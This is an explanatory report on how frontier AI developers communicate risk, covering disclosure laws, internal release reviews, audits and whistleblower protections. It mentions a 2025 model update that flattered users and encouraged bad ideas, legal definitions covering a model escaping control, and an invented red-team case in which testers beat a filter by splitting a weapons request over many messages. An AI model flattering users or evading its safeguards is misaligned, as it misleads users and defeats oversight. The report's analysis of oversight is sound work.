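# How AI developers communicate risk: internal reporting, transparency reports, external audits and stakeholder engagement

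## What risk communication means for an AI developer

Risk communication is the exchange of information and opinion about a hazard among the people who create it, study it, regulate it or are affected by it. The field developed around nuclear power, chemicals and public health, and familiar examples include drug labels, flood warnings and public hearings. At a company that builds artificial intelligence (AI), it includes an engineer's note to a manager about a failed test, a briefing for the board, the technical document released with a new model, an accident report to a state agency and a warning on a chat screen. Most of the debate concerns the developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, which are used in products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

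### Who knows what

AI developers run the tests, hold the training records and watch how people use their products. They also use new models for their own work before anyone outside can try them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested, concluded that the leading laboratories have the most information about what their models can do and what risks they pose. Outsiders can test a model once it is released, but the report found that companies' terms of service often forbid safety research, so a researcher who finds a flaw may lose access. Outsiders cannot test an unreleased model without the developer's permission, or recheck a result if the developer withholds the questions and transcripts, so they have to rely on the developer's word for most of what matters.

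Unequal information does the most damage when the better-informed side profits from silence. Bommasani and colleagues give examples from two older industries, tobacco and oil. Tobacco companies' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful, yet from 1954 they paid for public statements stressing that the science was uncertain. The first American warning, in 1966, was a single line on the packet, and the companies had lobbied to keep it that short. ExxonMobil's researchers modelled global warming with 63 to 83 per cent accuracy, while the company publicly called such projections speculative.

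Neither case fits AI exactly. The tobacco companies were hiding what they had established, whereas AI developers are often unsure what a test result means. Even a candid account of a weak test leaves readers poorly informed. Bommasani and colleagues argue that developers can disclose only what they have found out, and that they cannot fully understand such a fast-spreading technology on their own.

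### Three aims that are easy to confuse

A developer that communicates about risk may want to inform people's decisions, give evidence that others can check, or listen. Informing people succeeds if they make better choices, evidence is useful if a sceptic could use it to find a mistake, and listening works if what people say can change a decision.

Doing one of these three things does not accomplish the others. An error warning on a chat screen may lead a user to double-check an answer, but it gives a sceptic nothing to examine. Two hundred pages of test results may satisfy a specialist but be useless to a parent deciding whether a child should use the product. California's frontier AI law, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), touches on all three, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a public archive of AI laws. Large developers must publish summaries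 of their risk assessments. No developer may make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and every developer must give the public a way to contact it. The contact requirement is the weakest of these provisions because it does not require developers to reply.

### The audiences and their decisions

What an audience needs to know depends on what it has to decide.

| Audience | Decision | What it needs to know |
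|---|---|---|
| Staff | What to fix, and whether to raise an objection | Exact results, methods and failures |
| Executives and board | Whether to train, release or hold back a model | The risk set against the company's own limits, the options, and how sure the testers are |
| Regulators | Whether to ask questions, demand changes or seek a penalty | Whether the company kept to the law and its own policy, with enough detail to check |
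| Auditors | What they can vouch for, and how firmly | Underlying records, unredacted documents, access to staff |
| Business customers | Whether to build on the model, and with what added safeguards | Intended uses, known weaknesses, changes between versions |
| Users | Whether to rely on an answer, and for what | Where the model tends to fail, and how to report a problem |
| The public | What risks to accept, and what to ask of lawmakers | The serious harms that could happen, who would bear them and who is checking |
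| Investors | Whether to put money in, and at what price | Exposure to lawsuits, fines and withdrawn products |

Users who dislike a product's risks can stop using it, but, as Bommasani and colleagues point out, people in general cannot opt out of the effects on society when AI is everywhere. Advice on careful use therefore does little for the public. Business customers have an unusually firm claim to information in Europe. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on its rules, the developer must give them, without being asked, documentation that lets them understand a model's capabilities and limits. Investors have reason to care about disclosure because concealing risks can be expensive, as it was for the tobacco industry. Bommasani and colleagues cite an estimate that the 1998 settlement with American states required payments of $200 billion to $240 billion over its first 25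 years.

A handful of documents carry most of this information:

- A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it assesses severe risks and what it will do when a model crosses a threshold.
- A system card comes out with a model and reports its tests, known risks and safeguards.
- A transparency report is the public document that laws such as SB 53 require when a frontier model is released; a system card can serve as one.
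- A risk report appears periodically and argues how large the risks from a developer's models are across the whole company.
- An internal-use summary tells a state agency, in confidence, about catastrophic risks from the developer's own use of its models.
- An incident report notifies the authorities of a serious event.
- An audit report gives an independent checker's findings.
- A model report, under the European code of practice, goes to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models; the European Commission lists it among the filings it expects, next to safety frameworks and incident reports.

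### What research on risk communication adds

The most useful finding from older fields is that a message should start from the audience's decision and existing beliefs. *Risk Communication: A Mental Models Approach* (2002), by Granger Morgan, Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues, recommends interviewing people before writing anything, comparing their understanding of the hazard with that of experts, and writing about the gaps that affect what they will do. One of its cases is radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses. Some homeowners believed that it contaminated a house permanently, so testing seemed pointless to them and more detail about safe levels would not have helped. They needed to know that radon decays within days, so a house is safe again once the gas stops coming in. An AI developer has a similar problem with a user who thinks a chatbot looks up its answers in a database. That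 user may take a warning about errors to mean that some entries are out of date, and will not expect the chatbot to invent a court case.

Communicators often leave out uncertainty for fear of losing trust. Experiments in *The Effects of Communicating Uncertainty on Public Trust in Facts and Numbers* (van der Bles et al., 2020) suggest that this fear is exaggerated. Adding a numerical range to a figure lowered trust only slightly, while saying vaguely that the figure was uncertain lowered it more. The examples included unemployment and tiger populations, so the result may not fully apply to a frightening new technology. It does fit the history of tobacco, where companies used general talk of doubt to mislead people. A developer that wants its uncertainty taken seriously has to specify what it does not know, how far off its estimate could be and what would settle the question.

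Researchers also came to see risk communication as a two-way process. The US National Research Council's *Improving Risk Communication* (1989) defined it as an exchange. Fischhoff's 1995 history of the field describes practitioners who began by trying to get the numbers right and ended by trying to make the public partners, though accurate numbers remained necessary.

ISO 31000, the international guideline on managing risk in any organisation, includes "communication and consultation" at every step of the process, from setting the scope to treating the risk. Communication means helping people understand a risk and the reasons for a decision, and consultation means gathering feedback and information to inform that decision. Under this approach, a developer should start talking to outsiders well before release day.

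The AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023, spreads communication across its functions rather than making it a separate step. Under "Govern", organisations set clear lines of communication about risk, document the impacts of their systems and collect feedback from people outside the development team. "Measure" includes channels through which users and affected communities can report problems and appeal against outcomes, and "Manage" includes telling those communities about incidents and errors. Both documents are voluntary. SB 53 gives such standards some indirect force by requiring large developers to describe how they incorporate national and international standards into their safety frameworks, but the law does not prescribe a particular standard.

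### Which developers the laws cover

Three American states and the European Union now require developers to communicate about severe risks. The state laws share a template, which defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

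| Law | Threshold | Start |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 10^26 operations; further duties above $500 million in revenue | 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Same | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Same | 1 January 2027; safety frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 10^23 operations as a guide; stricter duties above 10^25 | Duties from 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026; older models by 2 August 2027 |

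The California date comes from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). New York passed its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in 2025 and rewrote it in March 2026 to match California's law. The act does not cover companies that only use or build on someone else's model, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Large developers must register with the state by the day the act takes effect. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported in November that registration had opened.

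Illinois followed when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives the law's two start dates, but the date for transparency reports is less clear. In the version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that one chamber passed, the clause on these reports has no start date of its own, so the general date of January 2027 would apply. All the state laws may face a federal challenge, since a presidential order directs agencies to contest state rules they consider too burdensome.

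The template is limited in the risks it covers as well as in its reach. All three states define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes its developer's or user's control. A developer could therefore meet all of these duties without mentioning discrimination or emotional dependence on chatbots.

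European law is broader on both counts. The European Commission presumes "systemic risk" above 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. It can also designate smaller models, and there is no revenue test. The term covers harm to public health, fundamental rights and society at large. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that a model will meet it, so officials may hear of a model while it is still in training. A 2026 amendment postponed other parts of the AI Act but not these rules (Wilson Sonsini, 2026).

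### Trust but verify

Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a more demanding predecessor to SB 53, in 2024. He then convened the group that wrote *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which offered "trust but verify" as its guiding idea. Developers understand their technology best, so the state lets them design their own safeguards and explain them. Because developers also have reasons to present themselves favorably, somebody independent must be able to check the explanation. Bommasani and colleagues looked to outside evaluators and to legal protection for whistleblowers and researchers to make that possible. In *Trust but Verify*, a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) describe SB 53 as a way to avoid choosing between rules written too early, which may entrench the wrong policy, and rules written too late, which may leave people unprotected.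 Disclosure produces evidence for better rules later. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, also calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that outpaces prescriptive rules.

California's ability to verify what developers disclose may be limited. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53* (2025), legislators responded to objections by dropping independent audits, which would have begun in 2030, removing assessments of internal use from the public documents, and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model*, a summary by Kumayama, Levi and colleagues (2025) at the law firm Skadden, adds that the Act creates no new liability for harm that AI systems cause. Stanford Law School's *California's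 Disclosure Gambit* (2026) objects that companies must describe what they do but don't have to prove that it works.

That objection is largely right about California. The attorney general can enforce the ban on misleading statements, but the ban covers false claims, not vague ones, and exempts statements made reasonably and in good faith. Whistleblowers and incident reports can expose a false claim, usually after the fact. Illinois has since restored the audit requirement. The EU's AI Office can check most directly, because it can demand documents and access to the model itself. However, the European Commission's *The Commission's enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* (2026) describes technical talks with developers as the office's preferred first tool.

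### One result, four readers

Suppose that a developer hires testers to trick a new model into helping with a biological weapon. They make 1,000 attempts and 12 succeed, a rate of 1.2 per cent. For a sample of that size, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from roughly 0.7 to 2.1 per cent. The company's safety framework permits release only below 0.5 per cent. In nine of the 12 successes, the tester had spread the request over a long conversation. The case is invented, but a developer might write it up like this:

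- To the engineer: "12 of 1,000 attempts got through, 9 of them by splitting the request over more than 20 messages. The filter reads only the last 8. Transcripts and settings attached. Please widen the window and rerun the full set."
- To the board: "The model fails our release test. Skilled testers beat the safeguard about once in 80 tries, and our limit is once in 200. Chance does not explain the gap. We recommend a two-week delay for a repair and a new test. Real attackers may have more time than our testers did."
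- To the regulator: "Our framework sets a limit of 0.5 per cent. We measured 1.2 per cent (95 per cent interval 0.7 to 2.1) in 1,000 attempts by contractors whom we paid. We have postponed release and will send the new results. We have withheld the successful prompts for public safety and will show them to your staff on request."
- To the user, at release: "This assistant blocks most attempts to get help with weapons, but not all. It may sometimes stop an ordinary conversation about biology. If that happens to you, report it here."

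The user's version leaves out the failure rate because almost no users make decisions that depend on it. It still has to be true in the engineer's judgment. "Our safeguards prevent weapons misuse" would be shorter and more reassuring, but the 12 transcripts would contradict it.

The interval covers only random variation in 1,000 attempts by these particular testers. Whether hired contractors behave like a determined attacker is a larger uncertainty, and no formula gives a range for it. The board's version mentions this uncertainty in one sentence, which an editor short of space might easily cut.

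## How risk findings reach a company's decision-makers

The engineer in the invented weapons test could read the transcripts of all 12 successful attempts, but the people who decide whether to release a model rarely read transcripts. They read an assessment that specialists have written from many such results, often with a review group's recommendation, and directors may get only a summary of that. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published procedures for these steps. At each company, specialists write the assessment, colleagues review it and management makes the decision, but the three differ in who can stop a launch and what the board is told beforehand.

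### The published procedures

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, in force since April 2025, staff run automated tests on every covered model before deployment and compile the results in a Capabilities Report. The report goes to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel drawn from several departments. The group can decide whether the model has crossed a danger threshold or ask for deeper research, such as laboratory studies or attacks by human experts. It also reads a Safeguards Report, which covers the ways severe harm could occur, how well each protection works, how much risk remains and the limits of the information. Those limits would include doubt about whether hired testers behave like real attackers.

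The group can recommend deployment, more testing or stronger safeguards, but OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision. Under the framework, the group should keep its requests as targeted and non-disruptive as possible while still reducing the risk. The board's Safety and Security Committee sits above the executives and can delay a major release until safety concerns are resolved, according to OpenAI's (2025) update on its voluntary commitments.

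A second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, sets out how the company meets Californian and European law. It requires a written justification for accepting a model's remaining risk, including the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. This is useful because it makes the caveats part of the decision. The board committee and the directors of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary must see material changes to the framework, but the framework does not similarly require that they be sent individual test results.

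Anthropic's procedure centers on its risk report, which it publishes every three to six months. Under version 3.4 of the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), internal experts draft the report and colleagues look for weak methods and gaps in the evidence. The draft and their criticism then go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy. These two decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for training and release. They then send the decision, the report and the internal criticism to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that elects a majority of the directors. The directors can therefore see what staff objected to, but only after the executives have decided.

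As an exception, Anthropic's board and the trust must approve the report themselves if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that its models add little to the danger from competitors' models. Since April 2026, the trust can also request an outside review. These checks matter more since the company loosened its rules. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that the original policy committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place in time. The current policy promises delay only in narrower circumstances, such as when Anthropic has a clear lead over its competitors. Otherwise, two executives decide how to respond to a bad result.

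Google DeepMind uses a safety case, a structured argument that a model's severe risks are acceptably low. In February, Google DeepMind (2025) announced that a "corporate governance body" would review each case and that general release would require its approval. In September, Google DeepMind (2025) extended the reviews to large-scale internal use of models with advanced abilities in AI research. Google (2026) names the company's Launch Review forum as the body that approves model releases.

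| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes | Staff, in a Capabilities Report and a Safeguards Report | Internal experts, in a risk report | Staff, in a safety case |
| Who reviews | Safety Advisory Group | Other staff, and usually outside experts | A corporate governance body |
| Who decides on release | Company leadership | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Launch Review forum |
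| Internal use | Covers agents that substantially advance capabilities | Responsible Scaling Officer approves relevant decisions | Safety case for large-scale use of models with advanced AI-research abilities |
| The board's part | A committee can delay a major release | Hears after approval; must approve if the case leans on competitors' risk | Not specified in the 2025 announcements |

On paper, Google DeepMind's reviewers have the strongest veto, since a release needs their approval. How effective that veto is depends on who the reviewers are and whom they answer to. Google DeepMind added a governance section to its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) in April, but *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter's critique, calls the section thin and objects that the company still relies on its own judgment with little outside accountability.

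OpenAI's procedure is weak in a different way because its safeguards have to "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and the reviewers decide what is sufficient. The invented company had a numerical limit, so anyone could see that its model had failed. A 2025 forum post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, welcomed the framework's attention to models misbehaving inside the company but concluded that, without a stated level of assurance, the framework was not much of a commitment. A flexible standard may be unavoidable while the science is young, but it means a decision can depend on how someone words a summary.

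### The Columbia slide

The loss of the space shuttle Columbia shows how much wording can matter. About 82 seconds after launch on 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank and hit the left wing. Engineers from NASA and its contractors had a few days to work out whether the shuttle could survive re-entry. They used Crater, a program based on tests with much smaller debris, and presented their findings in slides on 24 January.

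The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) printed one of these slides in its report, with an analysis by Edward Tufte, an expert on presenting evidence. The slide was titled "Review of Test Data Indicates Conservatism for Tile Penetration". A busy manager could easily take "conservatism" to mean that the shuttle had a margin of safety, but the engineers meant that Crater had predicted deeper damage to the heat-resistant tiles than the tests had produced.

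The most important fact was at the bottom of the slide, in small type. The flight condition was "significantly outside of test database". The engineers were relying on tests with 3 cubic inches of foam, but the piece that hit the shuttle's wing was 1,920 cubic inches, about 640 times larger. They used "significant" or "significantly" five times on the slide, for anything from a measurable difference to damage that could destroy the shuttle.

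Every statement on the slide was defensible, but the board concluded that a senior manager might read it without realising that lives were at stake. The board also criticised NASA's "endemic use of PowerPoint briefing slides instead of technical papers". A manager then summarised the briefing aloud for the mission's leaders, leaving out more detail, and they concluded that the foam did not endanger the flight. Columbia broke up on 1 February, killing all seven astronauts.

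A clearer title would have helped, such as "The foam was 640 times larger than in our tests, and we do not know whether the wing is intact." That would have led naturally to a request for photographs. But engineers had already asked for satellite images, and managers had not pursued them. The slide also dealt with tiles, while the fatal hole was in the wing's front edge. Clearer writing could not have made up for a weak analysis or for managers who did not want to look.

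The investigators found two deeper problems. Engineers had to prove the shuttle was unsafe, when the usual rule was to prove it safe. And NASA's safety staff got their funding from the shuttle programme they were supposed to check.

### How findings get lost at AI companies

OpenAI had a milder failure of the same kind in April 2025. It released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that flattered users and encouraged bad ideas, and withdrew it within days. In its own review, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI disclosed that some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. The company had no launch test for flattery, and automated tests and a trial with a small share of users looked good. It gave those results more weight than the testers' impressions and released the update. OpenAI has since promised to let such impressions block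 a launch even when the measurements look good.

Short deadlines can cause testers to miss risks that they would have found with more time. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers days to examine new models, down from months. One person who had tested GPT-4 recalled that some dangerous abilities were found only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient and that it tested thoroughly for catastrophic risks. Both accounts can be true, because automation speeds up the tests a company already knows how to run but does less to help testers devise new ones, which can take weeks.

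A company may also decide to launch a model before the safety results arrive. Before OpenAI launched GPT-4o in 2024, its safety team had about a week for the main tests, and employees told the *Washington Post* that the company had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe. OpenAI denied cutting corners. Once a launch date is set, a reviewer with a worrying result has to argue for a delay, which puts them in much the same position as the Columbia engineers.

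Anthropic's policy allows some review to happen after a model is already in use. If the company starts using a powerful model internally between two risk reports, the next report examines how it made that decision and whether the decision still looks reasonable. If Anthropic determines that a model poses significantly greater risks than any it has publicly analysed, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. The Responsible Scaling Officer may well have seen the evidence earlier, but the fullest written argument can come after months of use.

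Directors depend on executives for an accurate account of what reviewers decided. Keach Hagey's *The Optimist* (2025), a biography of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, describes a board meeting in late 2022 about three contested changes to GPT-4. Altman told directors that the company's safety board had approved all three. Helen Toner, then a director, asked for the documents and found approval for only one. In this account, the safety board did its job, and the error arose when Altman reported its decisions to the directors. Any director can check such a report by asking for the original records.

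Most of these accounts are about OpenAI, and several rely on unnamed employees. OpenAI has attracted more press attention than most developers, so a lack of similar stories about Google DeepMind or Anthropic is weak evidence that they do better.

### The three lines model and internal audit

Banks and other large companies have long worried about executives who control what the board hears. Many use the three lines model, which the Institute of Internal Auditors last revised in 2020. Teams that build and sell a product are responsible for its risks. Separate risk or compliance specialists advise and challenge those teams. Internal auditors check whether the system works and report to the board. Jonas Schuett applied the model to AI companies in *Three Lines of Defense Against Risks from AI* (2023). Research and product teams would be responsible for the risks, a risk management team would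 oversee them, and internal audit would examine both.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer resemble the specialists in the middle. But the same officer carries out Anthropic's scaling policy, approves deployments under it, interprets it in doubtful cases and receives reports of possible violations. Anthropic limits this conflict of interest by letting staff report to a second recipient outside the officer's chain of command and by giving the board quarterly updates on such reports.

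Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's rules set up an internal audit unit that answers to the board. Anthropic promises regular internal reviews but does not specify who conducts them. It also commissions an outside review about once a year, which covers whether the company followed its main procedures but not whether its decisions were sound. OpenAI assesses its governance framework at least every 12 months, based on factors that its lawyers consider.

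Schuett argued for such a unit in *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2024). Internal auditors could identify risk practices that do not work, give directors a more accurate picture of the danger and serve as a contact point for whistleblowers. In the invented case, an auditor might compare the board paper with the 12 transcripts and ask what had happened to the sentence about determined attackers. Executives have little reason to check their own summaries this way.

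Schuett concedes that auditors slow a company down. They take up engineers' time, which a developer racing its competitors may resent. But internal auditors do not have to approve launches. They can review a sample of past decisions, which causes no delay to those decisions and may improve later ones. The expense of an audit team, which needs salaries and access to records, also looks modest beside what developers already spend on safety. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company's new monitoring system uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity it monitors.

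Two other objections are more serious. Few auditors understand frontier models, and a company that fills the gap with its own engineers will have them checking their friends' work. Executives can also control an audit team through its budget and its leader's career. The standard protection is for the board to appoint the chief auditor, hold the sole power to dismiss them and approve the team's budget, but this works only if directors care about what the audits find.

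Evidence for internal audit comes mainly from finance. Prawitt, Smith and Wood (2009), in *Internal Audit Quality and Earnings Management*, found that companies with better audit functions manipulated their reported profits less, although well-run companies may have both good auditors and honest accounts. This supports using auditors to find broken procedures and misleading board papers, but gives little reason to think they would notice a danger that a company's best researchers had missed. The New York Stock Exchange already requires listed companies to have an internal audit function, so a developer that lists there will need one. Its board would still have to tell the auditors to examine model safety as well as the accounts.

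### OpenAI's procedures under strain in 2026

A risk finding changed OpenAI's plans in the summer of 2026. On 7 August, the company determined that Astra, a model in development, might have reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks, the highest in its framework. OpenAI had also recently had a security incident involving Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. On 18 August, it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, for two weeks on its newest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold. By September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* had confirmed the "Critical" rating, the first at that level.

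OpenAI also admitted that it had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every training run in which models used tools. Under the new rules, a likely breach of a critical security boundary triggers an alert to the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. NASA's engineers, by contrast, had to prove danger before anyone would act. OpenAI went further in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in late September, arguing that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It was still writing the framework that would put this into practice.

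All of this is OpenAI's own account. In the August announcement, the company did not say who ordered the pause, or whether the Safety Advisory Group or the board's committee took part. Outsiders can see that the company responded to a finding, but not whether it did so because of its published procedure.

Meanwhile, OpenAI was reorganizing the teams that produce such findings. Its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, left in July as the company merged safety and research under one vice-president, according to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*. Chen (2026), in *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*, also reported that one executive would run both. The merger may bring safety staff into decisions earlier, but the person who sets their priorities is also responsible for research progress, a conflict that the three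 lines model tries to avoid.

Accounts conflict over who now assesses OpenAI's models for catastrophic risks, and outsiders cannot easily settle the question. The *Financial Times* reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which did this work. According to IT之家's *筹备IPO之际，消息称OpenAI已解散旗下风险防范团队* (2026), a Chinese summary of that report, the company had divided the work among existing teams by subject, such as biological and cyber security. OpenAI disputes the report and says the team still exists, according to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026).

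Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, has joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. The board's chair expects him to strengthen the Safety and Security Committee. A director with his background is better placed to ask for the transcripts a summary is based on and to understand them.

Independent confirmation of how these companies reach decisions is still scarce. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue that outside auditors should examine safety decision-making as well as models, using governance records and staff interviews, and that boards and executives should receive the full, unredacted results. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the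 company. Altman had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. The assessors' stated subjects are technical, and they would also need to see what the board received to find out whether a warning reached it intact.

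## How employees raise safety concerns

When a warning from a safety test doesn't reach the board, the staff who ran the test are the most likely to notice. They can object to a manager, use a confidential channel inside the company or go to a public authority. California's SB 53 sets rules for all three options, and the European Union has older and broader rules. American law gives much less protection to a researcher who wants to discuss a concern with an outside evaluator. The dispute over OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026 centers on this kind of contact.

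### The route in California

Suppose the company in the invented weapons test released its model even though it had missed the limit in the company's safety framework. Under the text of SB 53 held by AGORA, the engineer who ran the test would be a "covered employee", someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Covered employees' reports are protected if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company poses a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken the state's frontier AI law. The second ground is easier to meet here because a large developer must comply with its own framework. The engineer could report the missed limit without having to show that the release endangered the public.

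The engineer then has several options:

1. Tell a manager, or another covered employee with the authority to investigate or fix the problem. The company may not retaliate, but it does not owe a reply.
2. Use the anonymous channel that every large frontier developer must provide. The company has to send an update every month on its investigation and on what it has done. At least once a quarter it must also share reports and responses with its officers and directors, leaving out anyone whom the report accuses.
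3. Go to the state attorney general, directly or through a hotline, or to a federal authority. The engineer can do this first, since the law sets no waiting period and does not require an internal report beforehand.

If a company fires an engineer who reported a safety concern, the engineer can sue. The engineer must show that the report more likely than not contributed to the firing. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have fired the engineer anyway for legitimate reasons. A judge can grant temporary relief while the case continues, and when deciding must consider how the firing might deter colleagues from raising concerns.

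SB 53 requires an internal reporting channel but sets no deadline for finishing an investigation, so a company could send updates for a year that all amount to "still under review". The law's million-dollar penalty applies to missing documents, false statements, unreported incidents and breaches of the framework, but not to a missed update. Employees who report anonymously may also be identified. If only five people have read the transcripts cited in a complaint, a manager can probably guess who made it.

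Other staff have less protection. A salesperson who saw the same transcripts would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. As LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains, that law protects people who tell the government, or someone with authority over them, about what they reasonably believe to be a violation of the law. It does not protect an employee who reports something dangerous but legal. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, welcomed the secure channel and the duty to remind staff of their rights, but judged the protections inadequate overall.

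The attorney general must publish anonymised information about employee reports every year from January 2027. This information should give outsiders their first idea of how often employees raise concerns this way.

### Illinois, Europe and Congress

From January 2027, Illinois applies most of the Californian procedure, including the monthly updates and quarterly briefings. Its AI act adds the state's emergency management agency to the list of recipients but leaves out California's rule on the burden of proof. The state's general Whistleblower Act is more generous, protecting any employee who tells a government agency or a supervisor about a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if the employer has broken no law.

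The legislature also added a sentence to that act forbidding retaliation against an employee who discloses a violation of the AI law in good faith. Neighbouring clauses specify who must receive a disclosure, such as a court, an agency or a supervisor. The new sentence doesn't specify a recipient, so read literally, it would cover a report to a journalist or an outside evaluator. A court might read it more narrowly. The sentence will also do little for the many AI researchers who work in California.

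The EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive requires companies with at least 50 workers to acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months after that. The directive protects contractors, job applicants and former staff as well as employees, and since August 2026 it has covered breaches of the AI Act. The AI Office opened an encrypted tool for anonymous reports in November 2025. A researcher in San Francisco can use it, but would probably struggle to enforce European job protections against a Californian employer.

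The European directive also protects someone who goes public after reporting to an authority and seeing no appropriate action within the deadline, usually three months. It protects someone who goes public immediately if they reasonably believe that there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, or that reporting to an authority would lead to retaliation or no action.

| | California | Illinois, from January 2027 | European Union |
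|---|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Staff who handle critical safety risks; other employees who report broken laws | Any employee who reports a broken law or a serious public danger | Employees, contractors, applicants and former staff |
| Who may receive a report | Managers, the attorney general, federal authorities | The same, plus the emergency management agency | The company, national authorities, the AI Office |
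| Anonymous company channel | Required of large developers | Required of large developers | Each country decides |
| Reply from the company | Monthly update | Monthly update | Acknowledgement in 7 days, feedback within 3 months |
| Going to the press | No protection | Unclear | Protection under set conditions |

A federal bill would fill some of the gaps in US law. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with bipartisan support. It would cover contractors as well as employees, and would protect reports of a substantial and specific danger from AI even where no law forbids the conduct. People who suffered retaliation could complain to the Department of Labor and later sue. When Illinois acted 14 months later, *Strict AI Safety Rules Coming to Illinois*, by the law firm Fisher Phillips, still described the states as setting guardrails without a federal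 framework.

### Why people stay silent

Fear of dismissal is only one reason employees keep quiet. For *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003), Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin interviewed 40 employees in industries such as consulting and finance, and 85 per cent recalled at least one occasion when they did not raise a concern with a superior. They worried about looking like troublemakers and damaging relationships, and about a quarter thought speaking up would make no difference. A legal ban on retaliation would not remove most of these reasons, although the sample was small and none of the interviewees built AI.

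People who speak up often suffer professionally. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees revealed 17 per cent of the cases. Of those whose names became known, 82 per cent said they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or had their duties changed.

Legal protection does not reliably prevent retaliation. The US Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' complaints, surveyed government staff in 1992 and 2010. Both times, about a third of those who thought others had identified them as the source of a report said they had been threatened or had suffered reprisals, even though Congress had strengthened the law between the surveys. The surveys measure employees' perceptions and cannot show how common retaliation would have been without the law,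 but they give little reason to think that a ban on retaliation is enough.

Financial rewards seem to have a stronger effect. Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 41 per cent of frauds in health care, where a whistleblower can claim a share of the money the government recovers, compared with 14 per cent in other industries. Health care differs in other ways too, so rewards may not explain the whole gap. Neither SB 53 nor the Illinois act offers a reward.

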